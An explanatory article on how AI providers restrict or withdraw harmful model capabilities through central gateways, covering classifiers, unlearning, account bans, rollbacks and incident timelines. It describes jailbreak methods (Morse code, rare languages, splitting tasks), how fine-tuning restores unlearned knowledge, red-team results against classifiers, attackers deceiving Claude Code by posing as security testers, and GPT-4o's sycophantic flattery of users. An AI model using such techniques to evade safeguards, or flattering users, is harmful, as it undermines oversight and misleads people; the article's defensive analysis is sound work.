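# Disabling harmful AI capabilities through central access points

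## How AI models are served and what the provider controls

A central access point, or gateway, is the set of servers that every request to an AI model passes through when the model runs on its provider's machines. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, and is often also the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models this way. People type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's answers. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download.

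If someone discovers after release that a model can give real help towards serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, a provider that serves the model through a gateway can refuse requests for that help, or all requests, from one place. If copies are on other people's machines, somebody has to find and change each copy, and its holder may not want it changed. Central access should therefore shorten the time for which a harmful capability stays usable, but whether it does depends a good deal on how providers serve models.

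### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing nodes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, explain that each connection between nodes has a numerical strength, called a weight, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large file of numbers. Nobody wrote the model's abilities into this file line by line, so an engineer cannot remove its ability to break into networks by deleting a line. Researchers have "unlearning" methods, which train a model further to suppress one ability, but Bengio and colleagues report that these can fail under pressure and can damage other abilities.

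Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading its weights onto suitable chips, feeding in text and computing the output. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights don't change while it runs. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without asking anyone. People without the weights can still use the model if someone else runs it for them.

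*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes, as a safety measure, that developers let people use a model without giving them its weights, which could be copied. The developer can then limit how people use the model. One advantage the paper lists is that the developer can revoke capabilities that later turn out to be unsafe.

A hosted model is one that people use over a network while the weights stay with the provider or its partners. A deployed copy is a set of weights running on machines that the provider does not operate. The user of a hosted model rarely interacts with the model alone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system with a hidden procedure inside, which may involve pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing. This makes it harder for scientists to work out what produced an answer,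 but much easier for a provider to withdraw something quickly, because the provider can change everything around the weights without users installing anything.

### One request through the gateway

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to look for a security flaw in some software. The request typically follows the path below, though the order of the steps varies between providers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

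The request arrives with a credential that ties it to an account. The gateway checks database entries that record whether the account is in good standing, which models it may use and how many requests it has left. The provider can edit these entries to ban the account, cut its quota or reserve a model for approved accounts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists such measures first among the restrictions that a developer can impose after release.

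A provider's control over access is limited by how well it can identify individual users. Some large customers route requests through their own gateway before they reach the provider's. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a financial-services company, which obtains the vendor's credential without sharing it with employees and checks each request against the employee's current position in the firm. Such a gateway can block an employee from a model through a data change. The provider, however, may be able to identify only the firm, in which case it cannot block one employee without blocking everyone there. O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that people who use a model through someone else's application are harder to identify than paying customers.

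Routing is the choice of which model answers a prompt. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) collects the large platforms' documentation on it. Amazon's Bedrock service can predict how well each model in a family would answer a given prompt, then choose one based on quality and cost. Microsoft's Foundry has a comparable router. Providers can use the same kind of switch to roll back a model, replacing the current version with an earlier one. This does not require specialized technology. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, includes a service whose administrator changes the active version without restarting it, and an exercise that sends 90% of traffic to an old version and 10% to a new one. Google advises most production applications to name a specific stable version. Pointing a general label at different weights does not affect customers who have done so, so the provider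 must also withdraw or redirect the named version.

The gateway then usually adds hidden instructions, called the system prompt, which set the model's role and specify what it should decline. Shevlane gives an early example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. An application put each user's question into a template of sample exchanges, in which mathematical questions received answers and a question about a presidential election received an apology, in the hope that the model would continue the pattern. Such instructions are probably the easiest safeguard to change, since the provider only has to edit text, and also among the weakest, since the model receives them as just more input and the user's words can work against them.

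A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of a request in Morse code, a request in a language that was rare in the training data, and a dangerous task split into innocent-looking questions that the user asks in separate conversations. One crowd-sourced effort gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones.

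Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, many providers add classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), called its classifiers "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse". If a request triggers one of them, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, a message tells the user so.

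At this step the provider can change what counts as harmful, how sure the classifier must be before it blocks a request, and what happens to blocked requests. The classifier has its own weights, so retraining it takes some time but doesn't change the main model. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, keeps moderation rules, routing definitions and verification settings in configuration files, so operators can revise the safeguards without retraining the model, or replace the model and keep the safeguards.

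The main weights are first used at this stage, but some of the settings here lie outside them. O'Brien and colleagues mention the context window (how much text the model can process at once), the number of exchanges before a conversation resets, and whether customers may fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Shrinking the context window makes the model worse at every long task, not just the harmful ones.

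A second classifier then checks the answer. Providers like to stream answers as the model produces them, so a check that waited for the end would come after the user had read the dangerous part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, compared a classifier that generates its verdict as text with one that produces a score through a small added component. The first performed better, but Anthropic chose the second for checking answers because it made streaming simpler.

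*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows how such scoring works. After each token, at position *t* in the answer, the classifier computes

$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{UNSAFE}}$$

Here *h*ₜ is a list of 1,024 numbers from the classifier's last layer, which depends on the user's prompt and the answer up to that point. *W* and *b* are learned numbers that turn this list into two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and *p*ₜ is the probability of "unsafe". Because *h*ₜ doesn't depend on later text, the classifier can score every point in the answer in one pass, and a gateway can cut the answer off mid-sentence once *p*ₜ rises above a threshold. The provider can lower the threshold to stop more harmful answers, but this will also stop more harmless ones.

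If the model has tools, the request may also lead to actions. The model produces a call to search the web or run code, and the surrounding software carries it out. A provider can withdraw a tool or confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents the model from affecting anything outside it. If the customer's own software carries out the action, the provider can control the model's call but not what the software does with it.

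Finally, the gateway logs the prompt, the answer, the time taken and the model version. Logging doesn't stop misuse by itself, but it is one of the main ways a provider can learn of it. The provider decides what to keep and for how long, and keeping data reduces users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that this overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised to keep no data. Anthropic said it needed the data to refine its classifiers and would not train models on it.

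Anthropic's products show how separate these layers are from the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that both rest on the same underlying model, that a restricted circle of cyber defenders gets Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and that Anthropic describes the safeguard layer as a configuration it applies at inference time. So if a classifier in Fable 5 blocks the programmer's security question, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, while a defender who asks the same thing through Mythos 5 can get an answer from the newer model. "Disabling" a capability at the gateway therefore means that the provider stops people from reaching it. The capability is still in the weights, and anyone who gets the weights by another route gets the capability too.

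### Four places a model can run

In the simplest case, the developer runs the model on its own servers. It is then also the provider, and can change every step above without another organisation's approval.

A model can also run on the servers of a cloud partner such as Amazon or Microsoft. The weights are then stored in the partner's data centre, and requests pass through the partner's gateway. The contract and the partner's software determine what the developer can change there, and the developer has to ask the partner to make any other changes. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to take care wherever partners have access to weights. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, takes recent outages into account when choosing a provider and uses the remaining providers as fallbacks. If a developer shut a model down on its own servers while a cloud partner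 kept serving it, this kind of routing could automatically redirect users' requests to the partner.

Third, a customer may run the model on its own machines under contract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists unreliable internet connections and data that must stay on the premises as reasons for local use. The paper is about open weights, but the same reasons apply to a private installation. The developer can ship such a copy with an expiring licence key or encrypt the weights. Shevlane thought these methods were probably less secure than cloud deployment, and pointed out that the developer cannot directly monitor what the customer does.

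Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents a typical release of this kind, published on the public repository Hugging Face under a permissive licence. Its makers recommend that whoever runs the model should moderate inputs and outputs, sandbox the tools and log the model version. A gateway can enforce many of these controls, but here they are only advice. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain that a host can monitor, limit, revoke, update and discontinue a model, but loses each of these powers over any copy that is downloaded. The developer cannot take the release back either.

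"Outside provider control" describes individual copies of a model, because the same model can be in several of these places at once. For example, a company may host an open-weight model behind a strict gateway while thousands of people run it at home. The term applies to the whole model only when every copy is out of the provider's reach.

### The claim in five premises

The claim under test is comparative. It holds that when a model turns out to have a harmful capability, central access ends the danger sooner than would be possible with deployed copies. In its strongest form it rests on five premises:

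1. Every route to the model passes the gateway.
2. A change at the gateway reaches all users at once.
3. The provider notices the harmful capability and acts on it soon.
4. The mitigation holds.
5. Users cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

The first two conditions concern engineering and ownership. They are almost guaranteed to hold when the model runs only on the developer's servers, depend on other firms when partners host it, and are false for downloaded models. The third depends on people recognizing the danger, which could take months even if the provider can disable a capability in seconds. O'Brien and colleagues expect some dangers to appear only after release, for instance when users find new ways to build on a model. The fourth depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. The fifth depends on what is available outside the provider's systems. Even if a gateway worked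 perfectly, the danger could stay much the same because a rival's model could do the same thing.

The claim is comparative, so it can still hold if most of these premises are somewhat false. For example, a classifier that misses some misuse may still prevent more harm than a patch that half the holders of a copy never install. The third premise is harder to judge in this way. A provider with logs can see misuse that the developer of an open-weight model cannot. But as Bengio and colleagues observe, open release lets many more people study a model and test it for vulnerabilities, which makes it more likely that somebody finds the harmful flaw.

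## Ways to disable a capability at the gateway

Suppose a provider finds out that its hosted model can write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do something its owner never allowed. "Disabling" this capability could mean three things. Removal means changing the model so it can no longer write exploits. Blocking means leaving the model as it is but stopping users from getting exploits out of it. Withdrawal means no longer offering the model.

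Models with this capability exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file.

Withdrawing the model is quickest because the provider can stop answering requests without deciding which ones are dangerous. Blocking only dangerous requests takes longer because someone has to distinguish exploits from ordinary programming and then check that the safeguards apply that distinction. Blocking is still common because it lets people keep using the model for other purposes.

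Removing a capability from a model is slow because the provider has to train the model further, then test whether the capability is gone and whether anything else has broken. It is rare partly because dangerous skills overlap heavily with useful ones. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coding, which is valuable for legitimate work but which people could also misuse for attacks. A model that doesn't understand how a memory error lets an attacker take over a program will probably also be worse at finding and repairing memory errors.

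O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between containment and remediation. In their example, a user works with a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The provider can contain the incident by disabling the user's account, but to remedy it the provider has to change what the model will produce, which takes time and may require a lot of experimenting. A provider that discovers the exploit-writing capability could therefore withdraw the model within the hour, bring it back with a block some days later, and never remove the capability itself.

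### Why further training often only hides knowledge

The usual attempt at removal is unlearning. In the notation of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearning algorithm takes a trained model, a set of examples to forget and a set of examples to retain, and produces a new model:

$$f_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{U}(f_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{forget}}, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Ideally, the new model would behave like one trained from scratch without the examples in *D*_forget. But training that penalises a model for certain answers can stop it from giving them without removing the knowledge behind them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the answers.

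*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) looked for the change inside a model. It compared how the model represented the same input before and after unlearning, layer by layer, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers that a layer produces before unlearning, and *h*′ is the list it produces afterwards. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, so the layer does much the same thing as before. In tests on five languages, the similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger drop for Chinese, and fell sharply only in the later ones. The model still processed the sensitive content, and unlearning had mostly changed the final steps, which turn this processing into words.

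Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that unlearning only hid. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can be enough. According to *Erase or Hide?*, retraining a superficially unlearned model on part of the forgotten material can also restore other parts. Users may even restore forgotten content by accident, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring it back.

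A model may also be able to infer a forgotten fact from others it still knows. If it has forgotten which country someone was born in, for example, it may still know the city. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a method that maps the facts from which a model could infer the target, then unlearns enough of them to block every such inference. In experiments, models forgot much more deeply than with methods that treat each fact in isolation, and they remained useful. It is hard to see how this would work for exploit writing, though, because the supporting knowledge includes much of what any good programmer knows.

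For a hosted model, hiding a capability may be enough. Users don't have the weights, so they can retrain the model only if the provider lets them. Some providers do, and *Erase or Hide?* gives OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an example. A provider that relies on unlearning therefore also has to close or screen fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues take a similar view of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. They note that this steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the capability, but they think it reasonable to class it with removal if users effectively can't reach the capability. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems more robust, but it can't be applied to a model already in service.

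### Five classes of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five classes: user-based restrictions, access frequency limits, capability or feature restrictions, use-case restrictions, and shutdown. A provider can combine these classes.

User-based restrictions change who may use the model. A provider can blocklist a person or group, for instance by internet address or verified identity. Everyone else can still get exploits, and so can a banned user who returns under another name if the provider doesn't verify identities. With an allowlist, only the users the provider lists keep the capability. The provider can impose the list when it releases the model or later. If it has already prepared a list, it can cut off the public while keeping access for emergency services, for example.

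OpenAI used this approach for Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release the model but give only a small group of "alpha testers" full access to its cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

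The general release came in stages too. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in the Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model would do defensive tasks such as secure code review but would not create exploits. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence when they came from accounts it considered high-risk.

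Astra therefore responds differently depending on who is asking. OpenAI notes that its published exploit-writing results show Astra's abilities with Daybreak Blue access, not in the default configuration. The restriction hinders honest security researchers outside the programme, and OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

OpenAI had made similar arrangements before. Neowin reports that the company offered an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. In November 2026 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026) describes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* as an Astra model. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI invites security teams to apply through Daybreak and says it trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

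An allowlist won't keep attackers out if they can take over an approved account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company under attack considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but shuts it down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Access frequency limits cap how much anyone can do in a given time. The provider can limit the number of prompts, the number of calls a model makes to outside software, the number of users, or the number of applications that people build on the model. Suppose an attack needs *n* prompts, the provider allows *r* prompts per hour on each account, and the attacker can divide the work among *k* accounts. The attack then takes at least

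$$T = \frac{n}{k\,r}$$

hours. With 300 prompts and a limit of 50 an hour, this is six hours on one account but only 36 minutes on ten. The whole capability remains available, just more slowly, and the honest users who lose most are those who run large automated jobs.

Frequency limits are more useful when the harm depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues suggest them to slow the production of misinformation. They also imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some people then use agents to destabilise a small country, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. Such limits would do much less against exploit writing, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

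Capability or feature restrictions change what the model does for its users. Some are fairly imprecise. For example, preventing a model from setting itself new sub-goals makes it less useful for a long attack, but also for any other long project. Output filtering, which uses classifiers to stop particular answers, is more precise, but the provider still has to decide what to block.

Anthropic's published rules for Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block exploit writing but let users fix known flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but not clearly safe. Anthropic can widen this margin to catch more misuse, but doing so blocks more requests from honest users.

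Exploit writing falls under high-risk dual use, because professional testers also write exploits, with the system owner's permission. An attacker and a tester could send the same request, and a classifier that uses only the text can't distinguish them, because they differ in identity and authority. Anthropic expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. A filter for exploits therefore works best with an allowlist, as in Astra's case, because on its own it either lets some attackers through or blocks the testers.

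Use-case restrictions limit what people may use the model for. A usage policy can ban high-stakes applications, but the provider must know its customers to enforce it, and an attacker can lie about their purpose. The provider can also replace the general model with a narrower one fine-tuned for a single application, or remove tools. Without tools for running code or reaching the internet, a model can't test or launch an exploit by itself, although a user can still copy the exploit out and run it. Only customers whose products depend on the banned application or the missing tool lose service.

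Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, or destroying the model. The provider may also promise not to bring it back until an independent review approves its return. If it's unclear whether an earlier version has the same problem, the provider may have to withdraw that version too. All users lose service, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic harm. They recommend that providers arrange fallback systems in advance. They point out that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its Galactica model after three days, before many applications depended on either. A company would probably be more reluctant to shut down a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products. After a shutdown nobody can get new exploits through the gateway, but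 the exploits that users already have keep working until someone fixes the flaws.

The table compares the classes for a model that can write exploits. The classes come from O'Brien and colleagues, but the ratings are the author's own judgment rather than measurements. Speed is the time from the provider's decision until the restriction takes effect on the provider's own servers.

| Restriction | Speed | Precision | Completeness |
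|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of users | Minutes | High, if the provider can identify the user | Low: everyone else keeps the capability |
| Allowlist of users | Minutes with a ready list; much longer if the provider must vet users first | Medium: honest users off the list lose out | High outside the list, if the block itself holds |
| Frequency limits | Minutes | Low: heavy honest users lose most | Low: one exploit may be enough |
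| Output filtering | Minutes to move a threshold, longer to retrain a classifier | Medium: some honest security work looks like an attack | Medium to high, depending on jailbreaks |
| Removal by further training | Weeks or more | Uncertain: related skills may suffer | Uncertain: the capability may only be hidden |
| Use-case policy | Days or weeks | Medium | Low: users can lie |
| Withdrawal of tools | Minutes | Low: all uses of the tool stop | Low: users can run the exploit themselves |
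| Shutdown | Minutes | None | Complete at the gateway |

### Retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak

A provider can change a classifier's threshold in minutes, but this helps little against a new jailbreak that the classifier scores as harmless. The provider must then train the classifier to detect the jailbreak, perhaps from only one or two known examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether so few examples are enough. The paper argued that nobody had built a defence that resisted all attacks, and that attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release, so providers should watch for successful attacks and adapt quickly.

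The method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and then writes about 1,000 variants that apply that strategy to other harmful requests, a step Peng and colleagues call "proliferation". They mixed the variants with harmless questions from real conversations and used the mixture to fine-tune a small classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does, so that it would learn what the attacks have in common and how they differ from ordinary use. They then set the classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as many requests as before.

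The experiment compared five defences against six jailbreak strategies, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. Because real attackers adapt, the researchers tested both new attacks of the same kind and modified versions that the classifier had never seen. Fine-tuning the classifier worked best overall. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for the familiar kind and by 93.6% for the modified versions. Another defence, in which a language model writes text patterns that filter out attacks, also did well against familiar attacks but considerably worse against modified ones.

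Proliferation with the full number of variants reduced the success rate of attacks on the system with the fine-tuned classifier from about 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over familiar and modified attacks. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly, but the researchers suspect this is partly because the classifier had trained on questions from the same collection.

These results support the idea that a provider can repair a block without changing the model, but "rapid" here refers to the number of examples, not hours. The benchmark doesn't include the time a company needs to notice an attack, test the new classifier and deploy it. It also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough by itself if a single answer can do great harm. An exploit for a widely used program could be such an answer,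 since the attacker would already have it by the time the provider retrained the classifier.

Providers have since built this kind of response into their operations. For Astra, OpenAI says it will run a round-the-clock programme to investigate new findings, and that it retests old jailbreaks to make sure its safeguards still cover them.

Classifiers have also become cheaper to run. Anthropic's 2025 system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, figures that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites as obstacles to using it widely. The newer system judges each answer together with the question that led to it. A very small classifier, called a linear probe, first scores every exchange, using numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines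 the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic tried this on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about 3.5% of the computing power of the older design. Only part of the drop from the earlier refusal rate of 0.38% seems to come from the new design, because the older design refused only 0.073% in Anthropic's new comparison.

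The evidence that the newer system is also harder to defeat is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the questions. Testers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed, the expected number at that rate is about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also differed in other ways, including which model the classifiers guarded.

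A refusal rate as low as 0.05% may be hard to match for exploits, because programmers routinely ask about software flaws, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

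## Measuring speed from first use to last use

Speed is better measured by the exposure window, which runs from when people can first use a harmful capability until they no longer can. A provider can often restrict a hosted model within minutes of deciding to, but by then people may have been misusing it for weeks.

The window has six parts. For a hosted model that can write exploits, detection lasts from the model's release until somebody at the provider sees a sign of the problem. Confirmation means establishing that the sign is real and how far the problem extends. Someone with the authority to act then decides on a restriction, and engineers build and test it. Rollout lasts from when the restriction is ready until it has reached every machine it will reach. The last part, residual access, is the share of use that the restriction misses, for instance because a jailbreak gets around it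 or the holder of a copy never installs it.

The parts can overlap, since a provider may impose a crude restriction at once and spend the following week on a better one. Companies can also shorten some of them by planning ahead. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide beforehand which events should trigger a restriction, who may order it and what procedure to follow. A company without such a plan has to make these decisions while people are using the capability.

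### Where central access saves time

Central access mainly shortens rollout and reduces residual access, since nobody has to patch copies one by one. Confirming the problem, choosing a response and building a fix may take equally long for hosted models and deployed copies, although a hosted provider can sometimes skip building a fix by shutting the model down or going back to an older version.

Central access can also speed up detection through the gateway's logs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models generally cannot be monitored centrally.

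However, logs only help if someone finds the right entries. O'Brien and colleagues expect providers to struggle to monitor every place where people use a model, and to collect more data than their staff can examine. A sensitive alarm will constantly flag harmless requests, a less sensitive one will miss attacks, and skilled attackers may evade both. In their hypothetical case of the destabilised country, the company learns of the misuse from investigative journalists, and the developer of an open-weight model could have learned of it the same way.

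### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful capability becomes usable on day 0 and we count the exposure over the next 90 days. We compare a hosted model with one that runs as many deployed copies, whose holders can install a patch. In both cases, it takes 13 days to detect and confirm the capability, decide on a response and build the fix.

Strictly speaking, the exposure window stays open as long as one person can still use the capability, so it would last all 90 days in both cases. Weighting each day by the share of use still possible is more informative. A day when everyone can use the capability counts as 1, and a day when a fifth of use is still possible counts as 0.2. The total is measured in days of full use.

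For the hosted model, the fix takes 0.1 day to roll out and leaves 1% residual access for the remaining 76.9 days. The exposure is 13 + 0.1 + 0.01 × 76.9, or about 13.9 days.

For the deployed copies, the remaining share *t* days after the patch comes out is

$$r(t) = f + (1-f)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here *f* is the share of copies that never get the patch, and *τ* is the average time the others take to get it. The exponential term means that the same fraction of the copies still waiting gets the patch each day. If *f* is 20% and *τ* is 30 days, which are assumptions and not real patching rates, about 49% of the use remains after 30 days and 26% at the end of the 90-day period.

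Adding up the days gives the total exposure

$$E = D + f\,(H-D) + (1-f)\,\tau\left(1-e^{-(H-D)/\tau}\right)$$

where *D* is the number of days until the fix is ready and *H* is the length of the whole period. With *D* = 13 and *H* = 90, the three terms are 13, 15.4 and 22.2 days, which make about 50.6. The copies that never get the patch account for 15.4 of these days, and slow patching of the others for 22.2.

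Now suppose the provider or developer notices the problem 50 days later, so that the fix is ready after 63 days.

| Time until the fix is ready | Hosted model | Deployed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 13.9 days of full use | 50.6 days of full use |
| 63 days | 63.4 days of full use | 82.6 days of full use |

Central access removes 73% of the exposure when detection is early but only 23% when it is late, because late detection means most of the exposure happens before anyone has a fix to roll out.

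The saving also shrinks in absolute terms, from 36.7 days to 19.3, but only because the count stops at day 90. If the count ran for 77 days after the fix in both versions, central access would save 36.7 days in each. In the late version, this would be a little over a third of the total.

The comparison changes more if the two sides notice the problem at different times. Suppose logs help the hosted provider have a fix ready on day 13, while the developer of the deployed copies needs until day 63. The hosted model then has 13.9 days of exposure and the deployed copies have 82.6. But outsiders could also find the flaw in the deployed copies early while the hosted provider overlooks it. If the times are reversed, the hosted model has 63.4 days of exposure and the deployed copies have 50.6. In this example, the hosted provider loses its entire advantage if it needs about 50 days to have a fix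 ready and the developer of the deployed copies needs 13.

A slower rollout at the gateway matters much less. If it took a full day instead of 0.1 day, hosted exposure would rise only from 13.9 to 14.8 days. An incomplete block would add more, raising exposure to 20.8 days if residual access were 10% instead of 1%.

Days of full use measure access rather than harm. Someone who wants to write exploits has no reason to install a patch that prevents it, so the 20% of copies that never get the patch could account for most of the misuse. The 1% of use that gets past a hosted provider's block may also come from the most determined attackers.

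### Two early shutdowns and a rollback

Real cases rarely have a date for every stage. O'Brien and colleagues give only the total time from release to shutdown, which was 16 hours for Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users got to post racist messages on Twitter in 2016, and three days for Meta's Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text that made false claims. These totals don't separate the time the companies spent noticing the problem from the time they spent deciding what to do.

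Both cases were also unusually easy to detect. Tay's messages were public, and people who got nonsense from Galactica had good reason to share it. Someone who gets a working exploit from a model will probably keep quiet about it. The 16 hours and three days are therefore poor guides to how long a provider would take to find hidden misuse.

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 has better-documented dates. The update had made the model, which many people used through ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is more a harmful tendency than a harmful capability, but OpenAI had to go through the same stages to withdraw it.

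OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all of ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

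Detection and confirmation therefore took about three of the roughly five days between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback. The decision and the first fix followed within hours. The full fix was a return to the previous version, so OpenAI had nothing to build. Moving the traffic still took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The rollback also left users with a working GPT-4o, whereas the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 withdrew the model.

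OpenAI could have avoided the whole period of use by holding back the update. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

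Accounts differ on who noticed the problem after release. OpenAI mentions early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, while Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation. If outsiders did find it, the hosted model benefited from outside scrutiny, often cited as an advantage of open models, but OpenAI could act on their findings for all users at once. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not reverse.

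### Ten days of banning accounts

Users could see GPT-4o's problem because it affected ordinary conversations. A group of spies who used Anthropic's models in 2025 was harder to detect because they took care to look like legitimate customers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

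The company detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated how far the operation reached, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. It doesn't give a date for the group's first use of Claude, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took or how much time passed between first and last use.

According to the report, detection was difficult because the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. The sustained scale of their activity, which peaked at several requests per second, eventually exposed them. This supports the argument for central logs, since only someone who could see many requests together would notice the pattern. It also means that some of the attack was over before Anthropic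 could detect it, because the pattern had to form first.

Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the ten days after detection. Blocking one account takes only a database edit, but Anthropic first had to work out which accounts belonged to the group. That probably caused most of the delay, and the gateway can speed it up only as far as the logs help identify the accounts. Anthropic could have ended the activity sooner by withdrawing Claude Code for everyone, but this would have badly disrupted honest programmers' work.

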